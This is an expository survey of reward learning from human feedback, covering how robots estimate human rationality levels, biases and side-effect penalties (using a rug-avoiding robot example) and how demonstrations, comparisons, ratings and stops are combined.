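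### Why behavior alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues against learning a person's rationality and preferences from the same behavior. It models a person as a reward plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behavior. A robot sees only the behavior, and for any reward, some planner would produce that behavior. Even perfect knowledge of what someone does therefore rules out no reward. Whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

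One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, at every moment, and always succeeds.
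- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails.

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases needs a longer program, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Reversing both its reward and its planner gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the person hates everything they seem to like. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, and that it cannot get these from observation alone.

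The reversed reward is also a practical problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a reward from several experts, some of whom may be adversarial, and estimates how much to trust each one. Even with the scale fixed, the comparisons don't determine the reward's sign, because negating both the reward and every expert's trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged.

The rug robot avoids the reversal because it knows part of the reward. The reversed explanation would require a person to like delays, wasted battery and dirty rugs, and then fail to get any of them. If people dislike long detours, as the robot assumes, the fall from 62% to 38% as the detour gets longer shows that β is positive.

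This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the robot has adopted normative assumptions. Calibration also relies on a normative assumption, that people plan for their own goals the same way they plan for a goal someone gives them. The next table shows how a failed assumption affects the estimate from the two detour costs when the true penalty is 3 and β is 0.5.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Estimated penalty |
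|---|---|---|
| The person values time and battery as the robot does | Every detour feels twice as costly to them | 1.5 |
| The person has no habit that favors one path | A habit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the detour | 4 |
| The person is equally reliable at both costs | β is 1 for the longer detour | 2.7 |
| The person pays as much attention to the rug as to the time | The rug gets half as much weight in their choices | 1.5 |

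In the first row, the robot would still choose between the rug and a detour as the person would, since for both of them a dirty rug is as bad as a detour of 1.5. It would choose wrongly only when it compared the rug with something else, such as the value of reaching the goal.

A designer can test some of these assumptions. They can check for a habit by removing the rug and offering the same two paths. Someone with no habit will take the detour that costs 2 27% of the time, while someone who takes it 62% of the time has a habit strong enough to explain all the earlier answers, even if they don't care about the rug. The designer can also put the rug back and add a third detour cost to test whether the person is equally reliable throughout, because the three log-odds should lie on a line. At a cost of 5, the person should take the detour 27% of the time. If they take it 40% of the time, a single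 β doesn't describe them. Some systematic biases will pass these tests or fit no β at all.

### How many separate levels?

Bajgar and colleagues use a single β for all the feedback. The opposite extreme would be to give every answer its own β. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that both extremes can fail.

Xing starts from the idea that people have limited attention. A person may choose almost at random because two options are nearly equal, or because a large difference is hard to see, as with a faint but permanent stain on a pale rug. If β can take any value for each question, the two cases look the same in the data. The person's answers at costs of 2 and 4 would fit either a penalty w of 2.5, with β values of 1 and 0.33, or a w of 3.5, with β values of 0.33 and 1. The robot learns only that w is between 2 and 4, and asking the same two questions again will never narrow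 that range.

Assuming one β when it varies can produce the wrong ranking. In one of Xing's examples, options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Only the difference between B and C is easy to see. The person chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. They choose the better option more often in every pair, yet the standard model with one β ranks B above A because B beats C so often.

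With a single β and no habits, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Here the sum is 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.4, which suggests that this model doesn't fit the data. Xing found similar inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and they were larger than sampling noise would produce.

Between these extremes, splitting by feedback type is a reasonable start, since the type determines the interface and much of the effort. Splitting by person also makes sense. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports that some economists argue much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is really a difference in how randomly they choose. But a model may also mistake real differences in taste for noise. One member of a household may take fewer detours because they care less about the rug, not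 because they are careless, and a robot that assumes a single w for the whole household can't represent this.

At the calibration stakes above, 100 answers estimate one level with a standard error of about 17% of β. Five people and four feedback types would make 20 levels and require 2,000 answers, which is more than most households would tolerate. A compromise is to assume that the levels are similar, so the robot starts each new person at the average level for that feedback type and adjusts it only as their own answers accumulate. The same approach suits tasks and sessions, where a person's β may rise with practice and fall with tiredness.

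Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) split β by batch and by feature in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Their robot arm carries a cup that should stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. Someone who demonstrates all this at once may neglect the laptop. The distance to the laptop then varies widely across several demonstrations, while the angle of the cup hardly changes. The robot says it is unsure about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

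Each batch has a separate rationality level for each feature. In the first batch, the laptop's level is low and the others are high. The second batch reverses this, because the person is now concentrating on the laptop. The robot sets each level to one of two values that the researchers tuned on simulated feedback, so the levels aren't fitted to the individual.

In a study with 12 people, the researchers measured how much the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best. The reward improved by 0.021 with separate rationality levels for the two batches and got worse by 0.017 with the same level for both. The difference was statistically significant, but both changes were tiny. The separate levels seem to have mattered more than the robot's explanation. When the researchers applied them to demonstrations that people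 gave without any explanation, the results no longer differed significantly. The study was also an easy test, because the robot always named the right feature.

If each feature has its own rationality level, the penalty for the rug can no longer be separated from the rug's level, a problem that the known task cost had solved. With different levels for attention to the rug and to time, the log-odds of the detour are β_rug × w − β_time × c. Choices at the two detour costs still give β_time = 0.5, but for the rug they give only the product β_rug × w = 1.5. The penalty could be 3, or 6 if the person attends half as closely to the rug as to the time. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, but asking the person to watch the rug can, if the robot correctly assumes that they then attend to it as closely as to the time.

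A single demonstration can also be split into two noisy choices. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) models the choice of a plan separately from the movement that carries it out, and gives the movement its own β for quality. For example, a person with a joystick may be sure that the robot should go around the rug but still let a wheel slip onto its edge. With one β for the whole demonstration, the robot has to either treat that slip as evidence about the penalty or trust the choice of route less. With two, it can attribute the slip to poor steering and still learn from the route.

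## People who are biased and not only noisy

People also err in consistent directions. They put off unpleasant tasks, judge an experience by its most intense moment, or are too optimistic. No value of β describes such people exactly. Fitting β still helps if the bias weakens all of a person's preferences by about the same factor, because that looks just like extra noise. If the bias weakens only some preferences, the robot can learn the wrong penalty whatever the value of β.

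### How three biases change a choice

Ghosal and colleagues simulated biased people by changing how they plan and then adding noise to their choices. The rug example shows how each change affects someone with β = 0.5 and w = 3.

A short-sighted person gives later rewards too little weight. Suppose the damage to the rug and the time the detour takes both lie in the future, and the person counts each at half its value. The log-odds of the detour fall from 0.5 to 0.25, as if β were 0.25. A robot that fits β in calibration finds 0.25 and learns the correct penalty. But suppose the detour takes time now and nobody will notice the wheel marks until next week. The person then halves only the damage to the rug, so they compare 1.5 with 2 and cross the rug 56% of the time. Whatever β the robot assumes, it will conclude that w is below 2. The second case matters more for a side-effect penalty because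 many side effects show up late.

Someone who attends to extremes cares most about the best moment of a path. In the simulation, they value each step at the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV, where r is the step's reward and V is the value of what follows. If each path has one costly step and then the goal, the difference between the detour and the rug shrinks from w − c to (1 − α)(w − c). This again has the same effect as a lower β, until α reaches 1 and the person cares only about reaching the goal. Their choices then contain no information about the rug.

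An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The simulation multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A negative τ produces a pessimist. This bias only affects choices with uncertain outcomes, such as the earlier path along the edge of the rug, which lowers the reward by 1 and carries a 30% risk of slipping and doing the full damage. The table compares the edge with the detour for an optimist with τ = 1.

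| True penalty | Unbiased person takes the edge | Optimist takes the edge | β fitted to the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 61% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 51% | 62% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 44% | 62% | 0 |

The optimist thinks a slip is less likely the worse it would be, so their choices barely depend on the penalty. The fitted β also depends heavily on the penalty the designer picks for calibration. At a penalty of 3 the optimist seems very reliable, and at 5 they choose the worse path more than half the time.

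### When fitting β worked

Ghosal and colleagues gave demonstrations from these simulated people to three robots. One assumed β = 1, one fitted β, and one was given the exact bias. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for those who attend to extremes, although regret often remained much higher than for the robot given the exact bias. For optimists and pessimists, fitting β did no better than assuming β = 1.

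They also simulated demonstrators who were both short-sighted and drawn to extremes:

| Robot | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fits β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Knows the biases | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last two results are too close to tell apart. Fitting a single number removed most of the regret here, even though that number did not represent either bias.

The researchers checked two likely reasons why fitting β sometimes fails. The fitted β might not carry over from one reward to another, or the noisy-rational formula might describe the behavior poorly. Both problems appeared with strong optimism. Neither appeared at a discount factor of 0.1, which makes a person extremely short-sighted, but the robot still did worse than one that knew the bias. In both cases, every candidate reward explained the behavior about equally well. They all explained it well when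 the person was extremely short-sighted and badly when the person was strongly optimistic.

A close fit can therefore fail to determine the penalty. If α is 0.95 in the rug example, the person takes the detour 50.6% of the time and the fitted β is 0.025. With this β, the formula matches that rate exactly for a penalty w of 3, but it also predicts 49.4% for a penalty of 1 and 51.9% for a penalty of 5. The robot would need about 25,000 answers to distinguish a penalty of 3 from one of 2. A designer can check for this problem by comparing the likelihoods of all the candidate penalties at the fitted β. If they are nearly equal, the feedback has not determined the penalty.

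### A bias that affects only one kind of feedback

Some biases affect one type of feedback but not another. A person demonstrating a path has to predict how the robot will move, while a person comparing two finished paths only has to look at what happened. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a wrong belief about how the robot moves should therefore distort demonstrations but not comparisons, though they did not test this.

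Suppose the person thinks the robot slips off the edge path 5% of the time, when the real figure is 30%. At β = 0.5, they steer along the edge in 60% of demonstrations. If the robot's model uses the correct β but doesn't account for the person's mistake, it estimates the penalty at 0.5 from the demonstrations. It estimates the correct value, 3, from comparisons between a finished detour and a finished rug crossing.

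Calibration makes this worse. If the designer tells the person that the penalty is 3, the edge is only 0.1 better than the detour, so a 60% preference for it implies a β of 4.25. The robot then gives far more weight to the distorted demonstrations than to the comparisons, whose β is 0.5. Yet it learns almost nothing from the demonstrations, because its estimate from them is about 3, the value used in calibration, whether the person's own penalty is 1 or 5. Using a separate β for each type of feedback does not prevent this, because the two types differ in what the person believes, not in how carefully they choose.

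Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate the belief instead. They watch a person perform tasks with known rewards and find the rules of movement that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. They need several tasks because the actions in a single task could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the target. In a simulated grid world, the standard method failed to learn the reward from a demonstrator with wrong beliefs, but succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs.

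They also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and a slower version of the game best explained their actions. The method then estimated where each player was trying to go and chose the thruster that would take them there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but the study did not use them to learn a reward from real people.

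### Modeling the bias itself

A person's bias can even help the robot learn the reward, if the robot has a correct model of that bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, and gave the robot the correct model of each. With enough data, seven of the eight taught the robot more about the reward, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people weigh gains and losses.

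A biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfect planner, who often does the same thing under many different rewards. In the rug example, a perfect chooser takes the detour whether the penalty is 3 or 30. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two cars, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged otherwise, so watching them removed about half of the robot's uncertainty.

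However, when the robot treated biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored them and kept its prior. This comparison is unfavorable to the noisy-rational model, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of fitting it. But a robot that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength usually still did better than one that assumed only noise.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much a slightly wrong model of the person can distort the learned reward. They show that the distortion can be enormous in the worst case by constructing a demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model but who badly misleads the robot. However, this demonstrator has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe.

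They also prove a reassuring result for models in which the log-likelihood curves downward everywhere as the reward changes, with a curvature of at least k:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the rug question at β = 0.5, k is about 0.059 for penalties between 2 and 3. If a bias lowers the share of detours from the predicted 62% to 56%, the divergence is 0.0076 and the squared error is at most 0.26. The robot's estimate is 2.5, a squared error of 0.25, so the bound is nearly exact. The curvature is proportional to β² when the paths are close in value, so the same small bias causes a much larger error if the person is also very noisy.

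In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues found that the error in the reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. One of their tests used a model trained to imitate ten real players.

Someone still has to decide which bias to model, and a wrong choice can lead to absurd results. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper, works through the nights and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that instead blames a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

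As an alternative, they tested learning the person's way of planning from data, with a neural network that turns rewards into actions. To rule out absurd explanations, they either supplied demonstrations with known rewards or started the network as a near-optimal planner. They ran both versions on twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, some biased, some noisy and some both, and measured how much of the maximum reward a robot earned using what it had learned.

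| Assumption about the person | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 67% |
| Noisy-rational planner | 80% |
| Learned planner, starting near-optimal | 86% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 90% |

All four rows use the same kind of network, which plans only approximately. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98%, and the learned planner that had some known rewards earned 87%. Although the exact planner treated everyone as near-optimal, it beat both learned planners on every demonstrator who was biased but not noisy. With a demonstrator who was noisy but unbiased, it earned only 9%. In these tests, ignoring noise did more harm than ignoring bias. The learned planners also needed 8,000 demonstrations, far more than any household would give.

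### A different β for every judgment

β can also vary from one answer to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, applies this to preferences between a language model's answers. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The β for that choice is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

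On the larger of two datasets, k was 30 and the threshold θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

That dataset has about 30,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, which means relying too much on the first piece of information. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, and trained a model on their preferences. The model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% afterward. Training with any fixed β instead lowered this to about 1.7%.

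The judge has to consider the choice itself. On the smaller dataset, a version that considered only whether the question invited bias did no better than a fixed β, because it also discounted the people who had avoided the bias. The method also works only for biases the judge can recognize. Relative to a fixed β, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point where it was right less than 55% of the time.

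The comparison with a fixed β is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because most of the training preferences were wrong by design and a model with any fixed β above 0 learns to follow the majority. A better test would use real annotators and compare the method with a baseline that discards the choices the judge distrusts.

The method has a further risk when used to learn a penalty. Suppose a judge considers every "rug" answer careless and lowers the β of those answers from 0.5 to 0.05, but leaves the β of "detour" answers unchanged. If the usual 62% of answers favor the detour, the robot's estimate rises from 3 to 8.6. The penalty then reflects the judge's opinion of rugs more than the owner's. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, but argues that it reinterprets people's choices only where psychologists have long documented irrational behavior.

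### People who are still finding out what they want

Someone who has just bought a rug may not yet know how much wheel marks will bother them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers. A service that assumed the early choices reflected the person's taste would misjudge it.

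What a robot can learn from a person depends on how the person learns. Suppose we know only that the person's average loss per decision shrinks to zero. The robot can then do almost as well as the person by assuming that their latest choice was the best one. But it can't work out how much worse the other options are, which it needs to know to set a side-effect penalty. For example, someone who always takes a detour may be avoiding a disaster or may be indifferent between the routes, and their average loss would shrink to zero in either case.

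The robot can do better if the person makes noisy-rational choices based on an estimate of the reward that improves over time. The robot counts how often the person picks each option, takes logarithms and divides by β, much as in the rug calculation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the robot's average error shrinks as choices accumulate, provided it knows β and the person keeps choosing every option at least occasionally. They conjecture similar guarantees for predicting the person's choice probabilities.

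Suppose the owner acts as if w were 1 for their first 20 answers and 3 after that. The robot's estimate is 2.6 after 100 answers and 2.96 after 1,000. It could approach 3 sooner by dropping the early answers, if it knew when the owner had made up their mind. The theory also assumes that the true reward stays fixed while the person discovers it, so it does not cover an owner who stops caring about the rug once it is old.

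### Telling bias from noise

Bias is clearest when a person usually picks the worse option on questions where the reward is known. Noise alone can't cause this, because even at β = 0 they would be right half the time. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more of 20 calibration questions wrong only about 2% of the time.

A second sign of bias is that β changes with the calibration reward by more than sampling error can explain, as it did for the optimist. But a steady β doesn't rule out bias. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated attention to extremes, β varied little at every strength of the bias, and it varied least at the strengths where fitting β gave worse results than knowing the bias.

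If the robot checks the feedback before pooling it and finds that demonstrations and comparisons imply different penalties, the person may have a wrong belief about how the robot moves. To test this, the designer can show the person the finished path after each demonstration and ask whether they intended it. If the estimates instead drift in one direction over weeks, the person may still be learning, which the designer can check by repeating some early questions.

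These checks work only if the calibration task can trigger the bias. A person who ignores next week's wheel marks will look unbiased in a game where every penalty is immediate, and an optimist will look unbiased if the robot never slips. The calibration task therefore needs the same delays and randomness as the room where the robot will work.

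## Combining several feedback types into one penalty

If two kinds of feedback imply roughly the same penalty, the robot can pool them. It multiplies the likelihoods of everything it has observed, each with the β of its own feedback type, and updates a single posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(feedback 1 | w, β₁) × P(feedback 2 | w, β₂) × …

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Jeon and colleagues give this rule for any mixture of feedback types, provided the pieces of feedback are independent of each other once the reward is fixed.

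For example, a person might have β = 2 in comparisons and β = 0.5 in demonstrations. To keep the arithmetic short, both types of feedback offer only two options, driving over the rug or taking a detour that lowers the reward by 2. The person picks the detour in a comparison, then drives the robot over the rug in a demonstration.

| Candidate w | Likelihood of "detour" in the comparison | Likelihood of "rug" in the demonstration | Product | Posterior |
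|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The contradictory demonstration lowers the average penalty only slightly, from 2.51 after the comparison alone to 2.39. If the robot assumed the same β for both types of feedback, the two answers would cancel exactly and the average would go back to 2.

The order of the feedback doesn't matter, and the prior enters only once. If the robot computed a separate posterior for each type of feedback and multiplied them, it would count the prior more than once.

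Jeon and colleagues show how one type of feedback can rule out rewards that another leaves open. In their illustration, a robot arm had to balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table, and it started with 1,371 candidate rewards. A designer first wrote a reward that worked in two training scenes. Many candidates fitted this feedback equally well but behaved differently in two new scenes. The designer then improved one of the robot's paths, which ruled out rewards that gave up too much efficiency to stay close to the table. After one more comparison, every remaining reward produced the right path in all four scenes. The illustration assumed a perfectly rational designer, so it did not involve β.

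### How much is one answer worth?

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes, on average, as the penalty moves away from its true value. It adds up over independent answers, and with many answers the standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a choice between the detour and the rug, one answer carries

information = β² × P(detour) × P(rug)

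A comparison provides 4 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.42 units of Fisher information about w, and a demonstration provides 0.25 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.059, so one comparison is as informative as about seven demonstrations. To estimate w with a standard error of 0.3, the robot needs about 27 comparisons or 190 demonstrations. If the person can also clip the corner of the rug in demonstrations, each demonstration is less informative, and it takes about 11 to match one comparison.

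The ratio also depends on the question. The β² in the formula is larger for the reliable person, but the other two factors shrink when the answer is nearly certain.

| Cost of the detour | Information in a comparison | Information in a demonstration | Demonstrations per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.059 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.037 | 0.26 |

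If the detour has no downside, the person picks it in 99.8% of comparisons, so the robot can predict the answer and learns little from it. In demonstrations, the person still makes mistakes often enough for the mistakes to be informative. Always counting comparisons seven times as much as demonstrations would therefore be wrong for most questions. Multiplying the likelihoods automatically gives each answer an appropriate weight, as long as the β values are right.

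### Pooling with one shared β

A robot that uses β̂ = 1 for both feedback types does not account for which answers came from the less reliable source. It uses only the overall share of detours, which depends on the mix of the two types.

| Feedback | Share of detours | Estimated penalty after many answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% demonstrations, 10% comparisons | 65% | 2.61 |
| Half and half | 75% | 3.11 |
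| 10% demonstrations, 90% comparisons | 85% | 3.77 |

The true penalty is 3 in every row, and a robot with the correct β for each feedback type would find it each time. With the shared β, the robot's estimate would rise if a household switched from a joystick to a phone app, as though the household had started to care more about its rug. Choosing a better shared β doesn't solve the problem, because the right one is 0.61 for the first mix and 1.77 for the last.

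### Adding up losses

Many practical methods train a neural network by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the data. If each loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. Whether a method follows the rule above depends on how it scales the losses before adding them.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, adds together one loss for each of these three feedback types. For a demonstration, the computer generates slightly distorted copies of the path, and the network learns to score the original above each copy. Corrections work similarly, but the network also learns to score the corrected piece above the robot's original movement. Preferences, which rank the robot's own paths, need no distorted copies.

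In Mehta and Losey's method, the number of comparisons the computer generates for each feedback type sets that type's weight, and no type has its own β. They gave all types equal weight. A hundred comparisons between one demonstration and distorted copies of it are not a hundred independent judgments, because the person steered only once, and any slip of their hand affects all of them. The network's output for each state also always lies between −1 and 1, so its penalties are not in the units of a known task reward.

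In a simulation, a robot arm had to carry a cup of coffee either close to a table or around a laptop. It received six pieces of feedback from each of 15 simulated people. Two pieces of each of the three types led to lower regret than six of one type or three each of two types. Corrections had an advantage in this test, because the robot updated its reward after each correction but received all the demonstrations at once.

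Mehta and Losey then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm, five people for each of three tasks. Their method had lower average regret than the three alternatives on every task, but its advantage over the one that imitates the person directly was significant on only one task. The alternatives used one or two types of feedback in practice, so the study can't separate the benefit of combining feedback types from that of the learning method. Participants thought the robot learned better with their method, but they didn't report liking the variety of feedback significantly more.

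The network doesn't need a list, made in advance, of what people might care about, which is an advantage for side effects. In another simulation, methods with a fixed list of features did as well as the network or better when the list was complete, but the network usually did better when a feature was missing, such as the distance to the laptop.

### Averaging separate models

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of feedback and then combined the models' predictions. They simulated six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description assigns an average reward to a cluster of similar situations, such as "wheels on the rug". Each model learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback.

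The experiments combined the models using a plain average and a version that gives less weight to uncertain models. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, combining feedback types worked as well as using the best single type. In a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

The rug shows why a plain average can disappoint. With 100 comparisons and 100 demonstrations, and the correct β for each, the standard errors are:

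| Method | Standard error of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.41 |
| Plain average of the two estimates | 0.22 |
| Comparisons only | 0.15 |
| Product of the likelihoods | 0.14 |

The plain average is less precise than the estimate from comparisons alone, so the robot would do better to ignore the demonstrations. Weighting each estimate by its information gives nearly the same result as multiplying the likelihoods. Metz and colleagues use similar uncertainty weights, but derive them from disagreement among parts of the same network. These parts can agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers mention poor calibration of the weights as a possible problem.

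The models' outputs also come in different units. In early trials, the researchers rescaled each model's output by its running mean and standard deviation before averaging. For the rug robot, this would remove information about the penalty's size. In the same trials, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections, the weakest type, did better than either of the pair alone, so leaving a type out can help.

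Their noise tests suggest that feedback types differ in more than average reliability. To make the noise comparable, they added noise to the rewards and generated most of the feedback from the noisy values. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions instead. As noise increased, models trained on ratings and comparisons diverged from the true reward faster than those trained on descriptions. Models trained on demonstrations were less affected, but they had matched the true reward less closely to begin with.

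Oddly, moderate noise sometimes improved the robot's behavior, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the model from giving too much weight to small differences between nearly equal options. A close match to the true reward was also a poor predictor of good behavior. A simulated humanoid learned to move almost as well as an expert from rewards that matched the true ones badly, though the rug robot has less room for such errors.

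### Turning feedback into orderings

Brown and colleagues translate feedback into orderings of paths the robot has on record. A comparison orders two paths, while a set of ranked demonstrations orders all the demonstrations and places the robot's own paths below them. The method computes the probability that a noisy-rational person would choose each path over all those below it in the ordering, then multiplies these probabilities.

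Each ordering has a β, which it shares with other orderings of the same type from the same person. The theory allows for different noise levels, but the experiments don't test whether using separate values helps. The researchers keep the orderings separate instead of merging them into one list, so contradictory feedback from one person doesn't create a cycle. When they add the losses, they account for how much data each feedback type contributes, reasoning that 1,000 comparisons should matter more than one demonstration.

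These orderings can make the evidence one-sided. While the rug robot still drives straight across every time, it compares a demonstration of crossing only with identical crossings, so the demonstration has the same probability at any w. Only demonstrated detours change the estimate, and each one raises it. After enough demonstrations, the robot would settle on the largest penalty it considers, even though the person crossed the rug 38% of the time. The problem shrinks once the record also contains detours.

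Mixing types did not always help. The researchers held the overall amount of feedback roughly constant and tried five mixtures in four simulated tasks. These are the final scores in two of them:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 754 |
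| All three | 3,640 | 1,580 |

Good demonstrations alone were also best at landing a spacecraft, while good and bad demonstrations together were best at walking near a cliff. The standard errors in the table are roughly 300 to 600, so the top scores in each column are too close to rank with confidence. But adding demonstrations of what to avoid clearly didn't help in either column, which is a little surprising, since that method might be expected to suit side effects.

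### Inferring one reward from everything

MAVRL, a method by Baur and colleagues, comes closest to the product rule while still working in larger problems. It uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as a replacement for a posterior that is too hard to compute. MAVRL models the reward of each action in each state with a normal distribution. A neural network supplies the mean and variance, so the method doesn't have to fit each distribution separately.

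Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch of feedback of each type.
2. Use the first network to get a mean and variance for the reward of every step in the batch, and draw a random reward from each distribution.
3. Use a second network to estimate Q-values, which the likelihoods of demonstrations and stops require.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of each type from these rewards and Q-values, and add them up.
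5. Subtract a term that grows as the reward distributions move away from the prior.
6. Add a term that is largest when the two networks agree, which means that the reward of a step equals its Q-value minus the discounted Q-value of the next step.
7. Adjust both networks to increase the total.

Comparisons and demonstrations use the noisy-choice formula, and stops use the rising-hazard model. For ratings, the method assumes that the person adds noise to a path's reward and reports which of several bands the result falls into. The method learns the boundaries between the bands. Adding a new type of feedback only requires specifying its likelihood.

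In small grids, each type of feedback affected the learned reward differently. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the path but little information elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could overrate places that the robot merely passed through often. Ratings showed where the goal was. Stops showed which areas to avoid but gave little guidance on what to do instead. This makes them a natural source for a side-effect penalty.

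Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback. On the grids they used one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The scores below are averages over ten runs, on a scale where 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | Best single type | Averaging separate models | MAVRL with all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 55 | 100 |
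| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 | 94 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 95 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 | 60 | 94 |

Joint inference beat averaging in every test. On the grids, MAVRL did about as well as or better than Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior, and took about 5 seconds instead of 155. Sampling has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward, which made it impractical for Lunar Lander. When the researchers made the robot's actions less reliable after training, rewards learned from all four feedback types together held up better than those learned from a single type.

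Much of the advantage of combining types came from having more feedback. With a fixed total of 64 pieces of feedback on the three grids, the four types together scored 62, 53 and 46, while the best single type scored 62, 70 and 75. Demonstrations and ratings did well together on the first two grids, scoring 99 and 88. A household that can give only a few dozen pieces of feedback may do better with one or two well-chosen types than with all four.

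These tests don't show whether MAVRL would get the size of a penalty right. Changing the scale of a fully learned reward affects neither the scores for behavior nor the measure the researchers used to compare learned rewards with true ones. To adapt the method to the rug, a designer could fix the task reward and use the first network to estimate only the penalty. They would also have to widen the prior, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because a true penalty of 3 is very unlikely under it.

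### When one type's noise setting is wrong

Baur and colleagues present not having to choose weights for the different feedback types as a strength. The noise settings determine each type's influence instead, so errors in the settings can give a type too much influence. They tested this with simulated people who were much noisier, or much more patient, than the model assumed.

- For comparisons, the true β was 0.01 and the model assumed 5.
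- For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the model assumed 10.
- For ratings, the simulated person's impression of each path had extra random noise that the model left out.
- For stops, the person was far slower to lose patience than the model assumed.

The next table gives the share of its normal performance that the combined model kept when one setting was wrong.

| Type with the wrong setting | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
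|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

A model that learned only from the corrupted comparisons kept 79% on the cliff grid and 25% on the sparse grid. One that learned only from corrupted demonstrations kept 19% and 10%. The other feedback types therefore made up for corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops almost completely, but not for a corrupted demonstration.

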